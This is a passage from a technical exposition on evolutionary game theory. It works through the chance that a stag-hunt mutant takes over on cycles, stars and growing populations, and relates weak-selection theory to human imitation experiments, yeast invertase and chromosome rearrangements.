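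A lone stag hunter earns 0 and has fitness 1. Its two neighbours earn 1 each and have fitness e^β, and half of their offspring land on the stag hunter. The odds are therefore e^β to 1 against the mutant. Once two stag hunters stand side by side, each earns (a + b)/2 = 2, while the hare hunters next to them still earn 1. From then on the odds are e^β to 1 in favour of the stag hunters, whatever the size of the cluster. Adding up the products of the step ratios gives

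$$\frac{1}{\rho_A}=1+e^{\beta}\,\frac{1-e^{-(N-1)\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\;\approx\;1+\frac{e^{\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\quad\text{for large }N\beta.$$

On a cycle, the stag mutant takes over with a probability of 18.9% at β = 1, compared with 2 in 10 million in the well-mixed population. *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2014) derives a closed formula for any two-strategy game on a cycle with exponential fitness. The paper sums the payoffs from the two neighbours instead of averaging them, so its intensity w corresponds to β/2. With that substitution, the formula also gives 18.9%.

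Here, stronger selection makes the edge of the cluster advance more reliably but makes the first step harder. The effect at the edge dominates up to β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, where ρ_A peaks at 20%. After that ρ_A falls, but it stays above 1/100 until β ≈ 4.6, about 74 times the intensity at which the well-mixed mutant loses its advantage. Since 1/ρ_A is again a sum of exponentials in β, the earlier convexity proof applies, and ρ_A does not cross 1/100 again.

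As the population grows, the selection strength at which the mutant loses its advantage rises on the cycle but falls in the well-mixed population. On the cycle, the factor e^β reduces the mutant's fixation probability only once, while the neutral benchmark 1/N keeps falling, so the mutant stays favoured up to roughly β = ln N, or 9.2 in a population of 10,000. In the well-mixed population, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

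The mutant's fixation probability thus falls exponentially with N only if selection opposes it over a range of mutant numbers that grows with N. This can also happen on a cycle. If two stag hunters earn only a = 1.5 each, a stag hunter at the edge of a cluster earns 0.75, and selection favours its neighbour at every cluster size. At β = 1 and N = 100, the mutant's fixation probability is then about 1 in 540 billion.

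Under birth-death updating, the cycle does not change the comparison between the two strategies. In the stag hunt with a = 4, the ratio ρ_A/ρ_B is e^(97β), the same as in the well-mixed population. With rare mutations, the population therefore spends the same share of its time hunting stag, but it switches from hare to stag much sooner on the cycle. At β = 1, about five stag mutants arise before one takes over a population of hare hunters, compared with 4.9 million in the well-mixed population.

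### Weak selection on a cycle

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary games on cycles*, had already derived the step-by-step odds for three update rules, using linear fitness. Besides birth-death updating, they studied death-birth updating, in which a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to fitness. In their third rule, imitation, a random individual either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour, again in proportion to fitness. Under weak selection in a large population, a mutant is favoured over a neutral one under these conditions:

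| Population | Condition | Stag hunt with payoff a: favoured if | that is, if x\* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | a + 2b > c + 2d | a > 3 | 0.333 |
| Cycle, birth-death | a + b > c + d | a > 2 | 0.5 |
| Cycle, imitation | 5a + 3b > 3c + 5d | a > 1.6 | 0.625 |
| Cycle, death-birth | 3a + b > c + 3d | a > 1.33 | 0.75 |

Under birth-death updating, the critical frequency rises from one third to one half because the payoffs at the edge of a cluster do not depend on the cluster's size. The population still visits the early states of an invasion more often, but this makes no difference when nearly all states have the same payoffs.

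For the same reason, the range of thresholds from 1/3 to 2/3, in which selection opposes both mutants, disappears. On a large cycle, weak selection favours one of the two strategies relative to a neutral mutant and opposes the other, except in a tie. Jeong and colleagues also found that the condition is the same whether the intensity of selection goes to zero before or after the population becomes large, whereas in a well-mixed population the order matters.

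Ohtsuki and Nowak also let individuals play with everyone while offspring still replaced only neighbours. Under weak selection, all three rules then give the one-third law again. With exponential fitness and birth-death updating, the barrier also returns, because the odds at every step are the same as in the well-mixed population. A lone stag hunter's chance of taking over at β = 1 is again 2 in 10 million. Local replacement alone therefore does not help the mutant, since stag hunters need to meet each other more often than expected from their share of the population.

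### Death-birth updating

Under death-birth updating, the lone stag hunter dies with probability 1/N per step, regardless of its payoff. It gains a place if one of its two neighbours dies and it then beats the hare hunter on the other side of the gap, which it does with probability 1/(1 + e^β). It is therefore (1 + e^β)/2 times as likely to die as to gain a place, a ratio of 1.86 at β = 1 instead of 2.72.

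The later steps are also easier. If a stag hunter at the edge of a cluster of three or more dies, the competitors for its place are a hare hunter earning 1 and a stag hunter from the interior, who has two stag-hunting neighbours and earns 4. The cluster's odds of growing rather than shrinking are then

$$\frac{1+e^{3\beta}}{1+e^{-\beta}},$$

about 15 to 1 at β = 1. The table compares the stag mutant's chances for N = 100, where a neutral mutant has 1%.

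| β | Well-mixed | Cycle, birth-death | Cycle, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 1.54% | 2.22% |
| 0.1 | 0.74% | 7.9% | 14.1% |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 18.9% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.66% | 1.3% |

Under death-birth updating ρ_A peaks at about 29% near β = 0.65 and falls below 1/100 at β ≈ 5.3.

Since the interior of the cluster takes part in the competition, death-birth updating gives more weight to what players of the same strategy earn together. In the stag hunt with a = 1.5 and β = 1, a mutant takes over with a probability of 5% under death-birth updating but almost certainly fails under birth-death updating. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's example with a = 10, b = 1, c = 9 and d = 3, strategy B is risk dominant, but everyone earns more if all play A. Under death-birth updating and imitation, selection on a large cycle favours A over a neutral mutant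 and opposes B, both when selection is weak and when fitness equals payoff.

On the cycle, too, the result depends on how fitness is defined. With linear fitness, Ohtsuki and Nowak's condition for death-birth updating changes from 3a + b > c + 3d under weak selection to a(a + b) > (c + d)d when fitness equals payoff. With exponential fitness, the weak-selection condition determines whether the edge of a large cluster advances at every selection intensity. Ohtsuki and Nowak's strong-selection results require positive payoffs, so they do not cover the stag hunt with b = 0, but their odds still apply for w below 1. Under birth-death updating, these odds imply that the stag mutant loses its advantage at w ≈ 0.96, where its own fitness is close to zero.

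Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak (2017), in *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection*, examined the limit as β goes to infinity. In this limit, a mutant in a coordination game never takes over under either rule, as in a well-mixed population. At β = 3, however, the mutant's chance of taking over is a few percent on the cycle and practically zero in the well-mixed population, a difference that disappears in the limit.

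Under death-birth updating, the mutant survives for N steps on average because it disappears only when it is randomly chosen to die. Under birth-death updating, it lasts two steps on average if residents earn more against it than against each other (c > d). If they earn less (c < d), the residents far from the mutant have the highest fitness and are the only ones to reproduce, so the mutant neither spreads nor dies.

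### Selection on survival

Whether selection of a given intensity acts on birth or on death makes no difference to the fixation probability in a well-mixed population, but it does on a graph. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019), Allen, Lippner and Nowak studied graphs on which every individual is equally likely to be replaced when there is no selection. They found that the condition for success under weak selection depends on which step of the update selection affects. If selection acts on the first step, where the whole population competes, the condition is the same as in a well-mixed population, whether that step is a birth or a death. If it acts on the second step, where only neighbours compete, the condition is the same as for death-birth updating.

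Update rules with the same weak-selection condition can behave quite differently under stronger selection. If a random individual reproduces and its offspring replaces one of the parent's two neighbours, more often the less fit one, then a lone stag hunter reproduces as often as anyone else, and its offspring always replaces a hare hunter. Each of its two neighbours reproduces just as often, and at worst their offspring always replace the stag hunter. The mutant is therefore at most twice as likely to be replaced as to spread.

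As β goes to infinity, clusters of two or more stop shrinking and ρ_A approaches one third, so the stag mutant never loses its advantage. A reversal would require the odds against a rare mutant to keep growing with selection intensity, which does not happen under this rule.

### More than two neighbours

If each individual has k neighbours, the critical frequency lies between those of the cycle and the well-mixed population. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* derives a weak-selection condition for large populations of this kind, in which the game itself can vary. Only the average of the games matters at this order. For a single game, the condition can be written as

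$$(k+1)^2a+(2k^2-2k-1)\,b>(k^2-k+1)\,c+(2k^2+k-1)\,d.$$

For k = 2 this is Ohtsuki and Nowak's condition for death-birth updating, and as k grows it approaches the one-third law. In stag hunts with b = 0 and c = d = 1, weak selection favours the mutant if x\* is below (k + 1)²/(3k²):

| Neighbours k | Critical frequency |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.34 |

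For k above 2, one can also keep the one-third law and change the payoff matrix instead. The correction adds H to b and subtracts it from c, where

$$H=\frac{(k+1)(a-d)+b-c}{(k+1)(k-2)}.$$

In the stag hunt with a = 4 and ten neighbours, H is 0.36, which lowers the threshold from 25% to 16%. The correction accounts for relatives tending to live next to each other, so a stag hunter meets other stag hunters more often than would be expected from their frequency.

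### Stars and moderate selection

McAvoy and colleagues studied the cycle, as well as the star described earlier, at intensities between weak and strong selection. They derive exponential fitness from a set of assumptions, and similar assumptions also lead to an exponential when selection acts on survival, with the probability of dying decreasing as payoff increases.

They compare three ways in which producers, the players who pay a cost to benefit their neighbours, can distribute that benefit:

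- A producer gives the benefit b to each neighbour and pays the cost c for each.
- It pays c once and divides b equally among its neighbours.
- It pays c once and gives all of b to one randomly chosen neighbour.

On the star, with one individual in the centre and the rest on the rim, the advantage of producers at intermediate selection intensities depends on their cost being the same however many neighbours they have. With 10 individuals, b = 5 and c = 1 under birth-death updating, producers who incur the cost only once have a higher fixation probability than neutral mutants and non-producers over a range of such intensities. If they incur it for every neighbour, their fixation probability never exceeds the neutral value.

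Producers can succeed in a population of 2,000 in which they divide the benefit. A producer on the rim loses 1 unit of payoff and gives 5 to the centre. To spread, it must first place an offspring in the centre. At a selection intensity of 1, it does so more often than not, because the centre's offspring rarely land on that producer's position.

A producer in the centre with one other producer on the rim earns 4, so its fitness is 55, while the others have a combined fitness of about 2,000. It is usually replaced before it reproduces, but the producer on the rim can reproduce and put a producer back in the centre. With two producers on the rim, the centre earns 9, and its fitness of about 8,100 exceeds the combined fitness of all the others, so producers are then likely to take over. McAvoy and colleagues' formulas imply that a producer starting on the rim takes over about 10% of the time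 at this intensity.

As on the cycle, the mutants face only a few adverse states, even in a large population. Selection that is too weak gives the central producer too little advantage, and selection that is too strong makes the first steps nearly impossible.

The peak of nearly 140 times the neutral value, mentioned earlier for this population, is a probability of only about 1 in 14,000 that the producer takes over. McAvoy and colleagues assume here that mutations occur during reproduction. Among non-producers, almost all offspring come from the rim and land in the centre, where offspring from the 1,999 neighbours soon replace them. A neutral mutant therefore takes over with a probability of only about 2/N², or 1 in 2 million. Even the producer's peak is below the 1/N, or 1 in 2,000, for a neutral mutant in a well-mixed population. Comparisons with the neutral value on a graph therefore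 depend on where mutants arise.

The distribution of benefits also matters on the cycle. McAvoy and colleagues calculated the outcome for ten individuals under death-birth updating with b = 4 and c = 1. If each producer divides the benefit between its two neighbours, producers are more likely to replace non-producers than the reverse at every selection intensity. If each producer gives the whole benefit to one random neighbour, non-producers are more likely to replace producers when selection is strong. The average payoffs are the same in both cases, but with random payoffs a non-producer sometimes receives the whole benefit and wins a contest it would lose if the benefit were divided.

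Under weak selection, replacing random payoffs with their averages does not change the result. The stag hunt calculations above use average payoffs, so at β = 1 they may not hold for individuals who meet a single random neighbour before each update.

### Why general graphs are hard

The cycle and the star are convenient because a few numbers are enough to describe their state. A cycle of 100 individuals has 101 relevant states and a star has 200. On an irregular network, the state must specify which strategy each individual plays, so 100 individuals can be in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different states. An exact calculation would need one equation for each state.

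Weak selection makes the calculation manageable because the first-order effect of selection depends only on the neutral ancestry of three individuals, as in the derivation of the one-third law. A population of 100 has 161,700 such triples, which a computer can handle. Under stronger selection, payoffs change the path of the invasion, so neutral ancestry is no longer enough to calculate the effect.

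Some of these calculations are provably hard, a result that Sample and Allen cite from a 2015 paper by Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak. The paper shows that no simple equation can answer some basic questions about invasion on graphs, assuming that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. McAvoy and colleagues cite the same paper as a reason for working with small, simple structures. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out exact results for particular graphs.

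Simulation is still practical when fixation is not too rare. At β = 1, observing about 100 takeovers by a stag mutant takes about 530 runs on the cycle with birth-death updating and 490 million in the well-mixed population. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) averages ten million runs for each fixation probability at a selection intensity of 0.01. It also simulates strong selection with death-birth updating on two kinds of irregular network with 50 individuals, and describes the outcomes as "increasingly complicated".

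Even mutants with constant fitness can fare differently on the same graph under different update rules. The star graph amplifies selection in some models and suppresses it in others, and *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* (2025) attributes the difference to the intrinsic death rate.

### Growing populations

So far N has been constant. Ashcroft, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants*, simulated well-mixed populations that grow during the invasion. Individuals compete under the Fermi rule. Both types also reproduce at the same rate, so growth itself favours neither. The population starts with 100 individuals and has 100·t^g at time t, where the exponent g sets the speed of growth. The payoffs are a = d = 1, b = 1 − x\* and c = x\*, so a − b − c + d is 1 and the scaled strength α is Nβ.

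In a growing population, α rises during the invasion, so chance has the larger influence at first but selection gradually becomes more important. With β = 0.1, α starts at 10, where a mutant with a threshold of 20% still has an advantage. With g = 0.5, α reaches 59 at about t = 35, and 59 is the value at which selection begins to oppose this mutant in a population of constant size. By comparison, a successful neutral invasion in a constant population of 100 takes about 200 units of time.

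Ashcroft and colleagues found that this sequence can help the mutant. For x\* = 0.2 and sufficiently weak selection, the fixation probability is highest at an intermediate growth rate. Early on, chance carries some of the mutant's lines past the threshold, and as the population grows, selection keeps them from falling back. If growth is too fast, selection takes over while nearly all lines are still small, and the mutant's chance of fixation is close to zero when g is about 1 or more. If selection is strong from the start or the threshold is high, too few lines pass the threshold early on, and any growth reduces the mutant's chance of fixation.

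The one-third law can also fail. With g = 0.5, the fixation probability can rise above its neutral value of 1/100 as β increases, even if x\* is 1/3 or somewhat higher.

The critical frequency moves to one half in the idealised case where a population drifts without selection for a long time and then grows so much that selection alone decides the outcome. By then, most populations have lost one of the two types. Among those that still contain both, neutral drift makes every frequency of A about equally likely, so A is above the threshold x\* and takes over in a share 1 − x\* of them. Without selection, A would take over in half of them, so the mutant benefits whenever x\* is below one half.

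Ashcroft and colleagues impose population growth from outside, as an experimenter might by controlling the nutrient supply. They deliberately exclude growth that depends on the strategies, as it would if stag hunters made the population grow faster.

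## Which regime real populations are in

The stag mutant keeps its advantage only while Nβ is below about 6.6, so both the population size N and the selection intensity β are needed to tell whether selection helps or hinders a real mutant. With β = 0.001, the advantage ends at a population of about 6,600.

Selection this weak has almost no visible effect on individual behaviour. A hare hunter who compares payoffs with a lone stag hunter copies the stag hunter with probability about ½ − β/4. An observer needs roughly 16/β² comparisons to distinguish this from ½ at two standard errors.

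| Population size N | β at which the stag mutant loses its advantage | Comparisons needed to tell this β from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.27 | 230 |
| 100 | 0.062 | 4,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.0065 | 380,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.00066 | 37 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000066 | 370 billion |

An experimenter could more easily estimate α, the scaled strength of selection, by starting replicate populations from different mixtures, without knowing N or β. If nobody mutates along the way, the chance that everyone ends up hunting stag rises with the initial share of stag hunters, following a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of about 1/√α. The width of the rise therefore gives α. At α = 400 (β = 1 and N = 100), the standard deviation is five percentage points, and the chance goes from near zero to near one between 15% and 35% stag hunters. At α = 26, where the mutant loses its advantage, the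 rise is gradual, and populations that start with 10%, 25% and 50% stag hunters end up all-stag in 13%, 44% and 89% of cases. A sharp threshold at 25% therefore means that selection in that population is already strong enough to oppose a single mutant.

### One influence among many

The usual argument for weak selection is that a game is only one of many things that affect an individual's success. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* argues that fecundity almost certainly depends on many factors, so a single one can shift the average only slightly. In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu and colleagues add that biologists often find one phenotype only slightly advantageous over another.

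This is a good reason to expect w to be small, but the one-third law requires Nw to be small. If the hunt accounts for 1% of fitness (w = 0.01), the stag mutant has an advantage in a band of 100 but none in a population of 1,000. For Nw to stay below 1 in a population of 10,000, the hunt would have to account for less than 0.01% of fitness. Population geneticists could be less careful about this distinction because they mostly studied mutants with constant fitness, which selection pushes in the same direction at every intensity.

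*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, by Wu and colleagues, shows that the ranking of strategies can change as selection becomes stronger, so weak-selection results do not in general remain valid at higher intensities, as some researchers had suggested they might. A modeller who relies on the one-third law therefore needs an estimate of Nw, and the argument that fitness has many influences does not provide one.

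### Small effects and small differences

"Weak selection" also has two meanings unrelated to population size, which Wild and Traulsen distinguished in *The different limits of weak selection and the evolutionary dynamics* (2007). Selection is ω-weak if the game has little effect on fitness, however different the two strategies are, and δ-weak if the mutant's trait differs only slightly from the residents'. The one-third law holds under ω-weak selection. Van Cleve explains in *Building a synthetic basis for kin selection and evolutionary game theory* (2020) that most frequency dependence disappears under δ-weak selection, because it typically enters only with the square of the difference δ.

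A version of the stag hunt with mixed strategies shows why. Suppose residents hunt stag with probability z and mutants with probability z + δ. If mutants make up a fraction x of a large population, their payoff advantage is

$$\delta\,[\,4(z+\delta x)-1\,].$$

The mutants' own frequency x appears only in a term with δ², so it hardly matters when δ is tiny. The sign then depends on whether the residents already hunt stag more than a quarter of the time.

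In a population of 100 that always hunts hare, a lone mutant faces odds of e^0.01 to 1 against it whether it always hunts stag and β is 0.01, or hunts stag 1% of the time and β is 1. The pure stag hunter has a 1.12% chance of taking over, above the neutral 1%, but the occasional stag hunter has only a 0.59% chance. The pure stag hunter's descendants earn more than the residents once they are common, which makes up for the early losses, while the occasional stag hunter's descendants earn less at every frequency.

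The one-third law therefore does not apply to a population that can change only in small steps. Selection opposes every small step towards stag hunting until the residents hunt stag a quarter of the time. The law applies to mutants that differ a lot from the residents in a game that has little effect on fitness, such as a strain that lacks a whole gene.

### How people copy each other

Experiments with human players give a direct estimate of β. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010), 400 students played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 25 rounds in groups of 16. Each student had a virtual position on a 4 × 4 grid whose edges wrap around, and chose one action per round against four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each and two defectors 10 cents each. A defector earned 40 cents from a cooperator, who got nothing. After every round the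 students saw their neighbours' choices and total payoffs. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same throughout, and in the other ten they changed every round.

The 15 groups with fixed neighbours made 5,760 decisions to keep or change an action. In 4,315 of these, at least one neighbour had acted differently from the player. The researchers fitted the Fermi function to these 4,315 choices, using the payoff difference between the player and the best-earning neighbour who had acted differently. With payoffs in euros, β was 1.20 ± 0.25. A neighbour who earned 10 cents more thus had a 53% chance of being copied, and one who earned 50 cents more had a 65% chance.

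Selection is not weak in the sense that matters here, even though single decisions look close to random. Suppose the students played the stag hunt for 10 cents per hare. A difference of one hare per partner adds up to 40 cents over four partners, which corresponds to β = 0.48 on the scale used for the stag hunt. In a well-mixed group of 16, the stag mutant loses its advantage once β reaches 0.27. At 0.48, it takes over with a probability of 4.7%, compared with 6.25% for a neutral mutant. The whole error range of the β estimate lies above 0.27. Traulsen and colleagues also concluded that β was so high that weak-selection results "may not always apply".

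The conversion assumes that people respond to a coordination game as they do to a Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody tested that here. Two other findings make it harder to apply fixation theory to these groups at all:

- Players often switched for no visible reason. Defectors surrounded by defectors changed to cooperation 25% of the time, and cooperators surrounded by cooperators changed to defection 28% of the time. For a group of 16, the two-state picture of rare mutations needs a rate below about 2%. The share of choices that imitation could not explain fell over time, but the fitted curve still puts it at 15% in the last round.
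- Defectors were more reluctant to switch than cooperators. Separate fits for the two groups imply that at equal payoffs a cooperator copies a defector 53% of the time, while a defector copies a cooperator 31% of the time. With such a bias, β = 0 no longer describes a neutral game, and 1/N is no longer the right benchmark.

Random switching also broke up the clusters of cooperators that spatial models depend on. Cooperation did not differ significantly between groups with fixed and with changing neighbours. *Consistent strategy updating in spatial and non-spatial behavioral experiments* (Grujic, Rohl and colleagues, 2012) analyses data from 400 players on the same kind of grid and likewise starts from the observation that people cooperate substantially less than the spatial models predict.

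### The yeast that was not a coordination game

Microbes seem the natural place to look for a coordination game because they reproduce fast and in large numbers. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* gives invertase production in yeast as an example and describes its dynamics as bistable. But the experiment it cites was published as *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* (Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden, 2009), and a snowdrift game is the opposite of a coordination game.

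Yeast cells cannot take up sucrose directly. Producers release invertase, which splits sucrose into glucose and fructose near the cell wall. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the producing cell captures only about 1% of these sugars, and the rest drifts to other cells. Gore and colleagues made a cheater strain by disabling the invertase gene SUC2. As *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities* describes, their producer strain depended on the nutrient histidine, which let them tune its relative fitness.

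In most cases the two strains settled into stable coexistence. When producers are rare, sugar is scarce, and they gain more from the 1% they keep for themselves than they lose by making the enzyme. When producers are common, sugar is plentiful, and cheaters do better because they don't make the enzyme. Each strategy therefore does best when it is rare, so b > d and c > a, and rare producers can spread without first reaching a threshold frequency. For other capture rates and metabolic burdens of making the enzyme, *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* describes two further outcomes, in which either producers or cheaters take over from any mixture. None of the three outcomes is bistable, so the invertase experiment does not support its use as an example of coordination.

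Another example in the same paper is the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, in which making the enzyme elastase improves growth once signalling cells exceed a certain density. This is closer to coordination, but it is a coordination game only if producers also grow faster than non-producers above that density. Non-producers may benefit from the enzyme too.

Even with a suitable microbe, measuring a weak-selection effect would take a great deal of work. *Fixation probabilities* proposes an experiment on two strains that help each other against a third. Half of the populations contain a non-interacting strain in place of one partner. If each partner starts at a quarter of the population and the benefit s satisfies Ns = 1, the helpful partner raises the other's chance of fixation by half a percentage point. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 55,000 populations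 in each half.

### Chromosome rearrangements

Geneticists encountered the barrier of the stag hunt decades before evolutionary game theory existed. In some chromosome rearrangements, two chromosomes exchange segments. An individual with two copies of the same arrangement, old or new, is fully fertile, but an individual with one of each produces some unbalanced eggs or sperm and loses a fraction s of its fertility. Under random mating, a chromosome therefore plays a coordination game against the one it is paired with, with payoffs a = d = 1 and b = c = 1 − s. The threshold is ½, so selection opposes a new rearrangement at every intensity.

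Sewall Wright (1941), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Reciprocal Translocations*, calculated how rarely chance overcomes this. For N individuals, and hence 2N chromosome copies, the diffusion approximation gives

$$\rho=\frac{1}{2N}\cdot\frac{1}{\int_0^1 e^{4Ns\,y(1-y)}\,dy}\approx\sqrt{\frac{s}{\pi N}}\;e^{-Ns}\quad\text{for large }Ns.$$

The integral is I(α, x\*) from the section on the sign reversal, with x\* = ½ and α = 8Ns. If mixed carriers lose 10% of their fertility:

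| Individuals N | Chance that one new rearrangement takes over | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 50 | 1 in 5,900 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 200 |
| 200 | 1 in 38 billion | 1 in 400 |

Yet related species often differ in their chromosome arrangements, so some rearrangements must have taken over. Russell Lande used these differences to estimate population sizes in *Effective deme sizes during long-term evolution estimated from rates of chromosomal rearrangement* (1979). If new rearrangements arise at a rate μ per chromosome copy, a population of N individuals produces 2Nμ of them per generation and switches at the rate 2Nμρ, which is μ divided by the integral. Comparing the observed switching rate with μ therefore gives Ns, from which an estimate of s gives N. Lande concluded that local breeding groups had numbered from a few tens to a few hundred individuals.

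The estimate of N is much more sensitive to errors in s than to errors in the rates. If rearrangements become fixed 1,000 times less often than they arise, Ns is about 8, so N is about 80 for s = 0.1. Raising the ratio to 10,000 increases N only to about 105, whereas lowering s to 0.01 at the original ratio increases N to about 800.

Later work re-examined s and the assumption that a rearrangement must spread by chance alone. Philip Hedrick's *The Establishment of Chromosomal Variants* (1981) examined other forces that could establish a rearrangement, among them inbreeding, unequal transmission to offspring, and an advantage for individuals with two copies of it. If that advantage is t, the threshold becomes s/(2s + t), so by the one-third law weak selection favours the rearrangement if t exceeds s.

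In *Lack of underdominance in a naturally occurring pericentric inversion in Drosophila melanogaster*, Coyne, Aulard and Berry (1991) directly tested for the loss of fertility. The inversion, a reversed stretch of chromosome, occurs in fruit flies on islands in the Indian Ocean. Theory predicted that females with one copy of each arrangement would lay many inviable eggs, but their eggs were fully viable because the two arrangements hardly exchanged any material in the inverted region. Coyne and colleagues argued that if rearrangements differ in how much harm they do, only the mildest spread. In a population of 1,000, a rearrangement with s = 0.001 spreads through the whole population half as often as a neutral one, while one with s = 0.1 practically never does. A small Ns can come from a small population or a mild rearrangement, and we cannot tell which from the fixed rearrangements alone.
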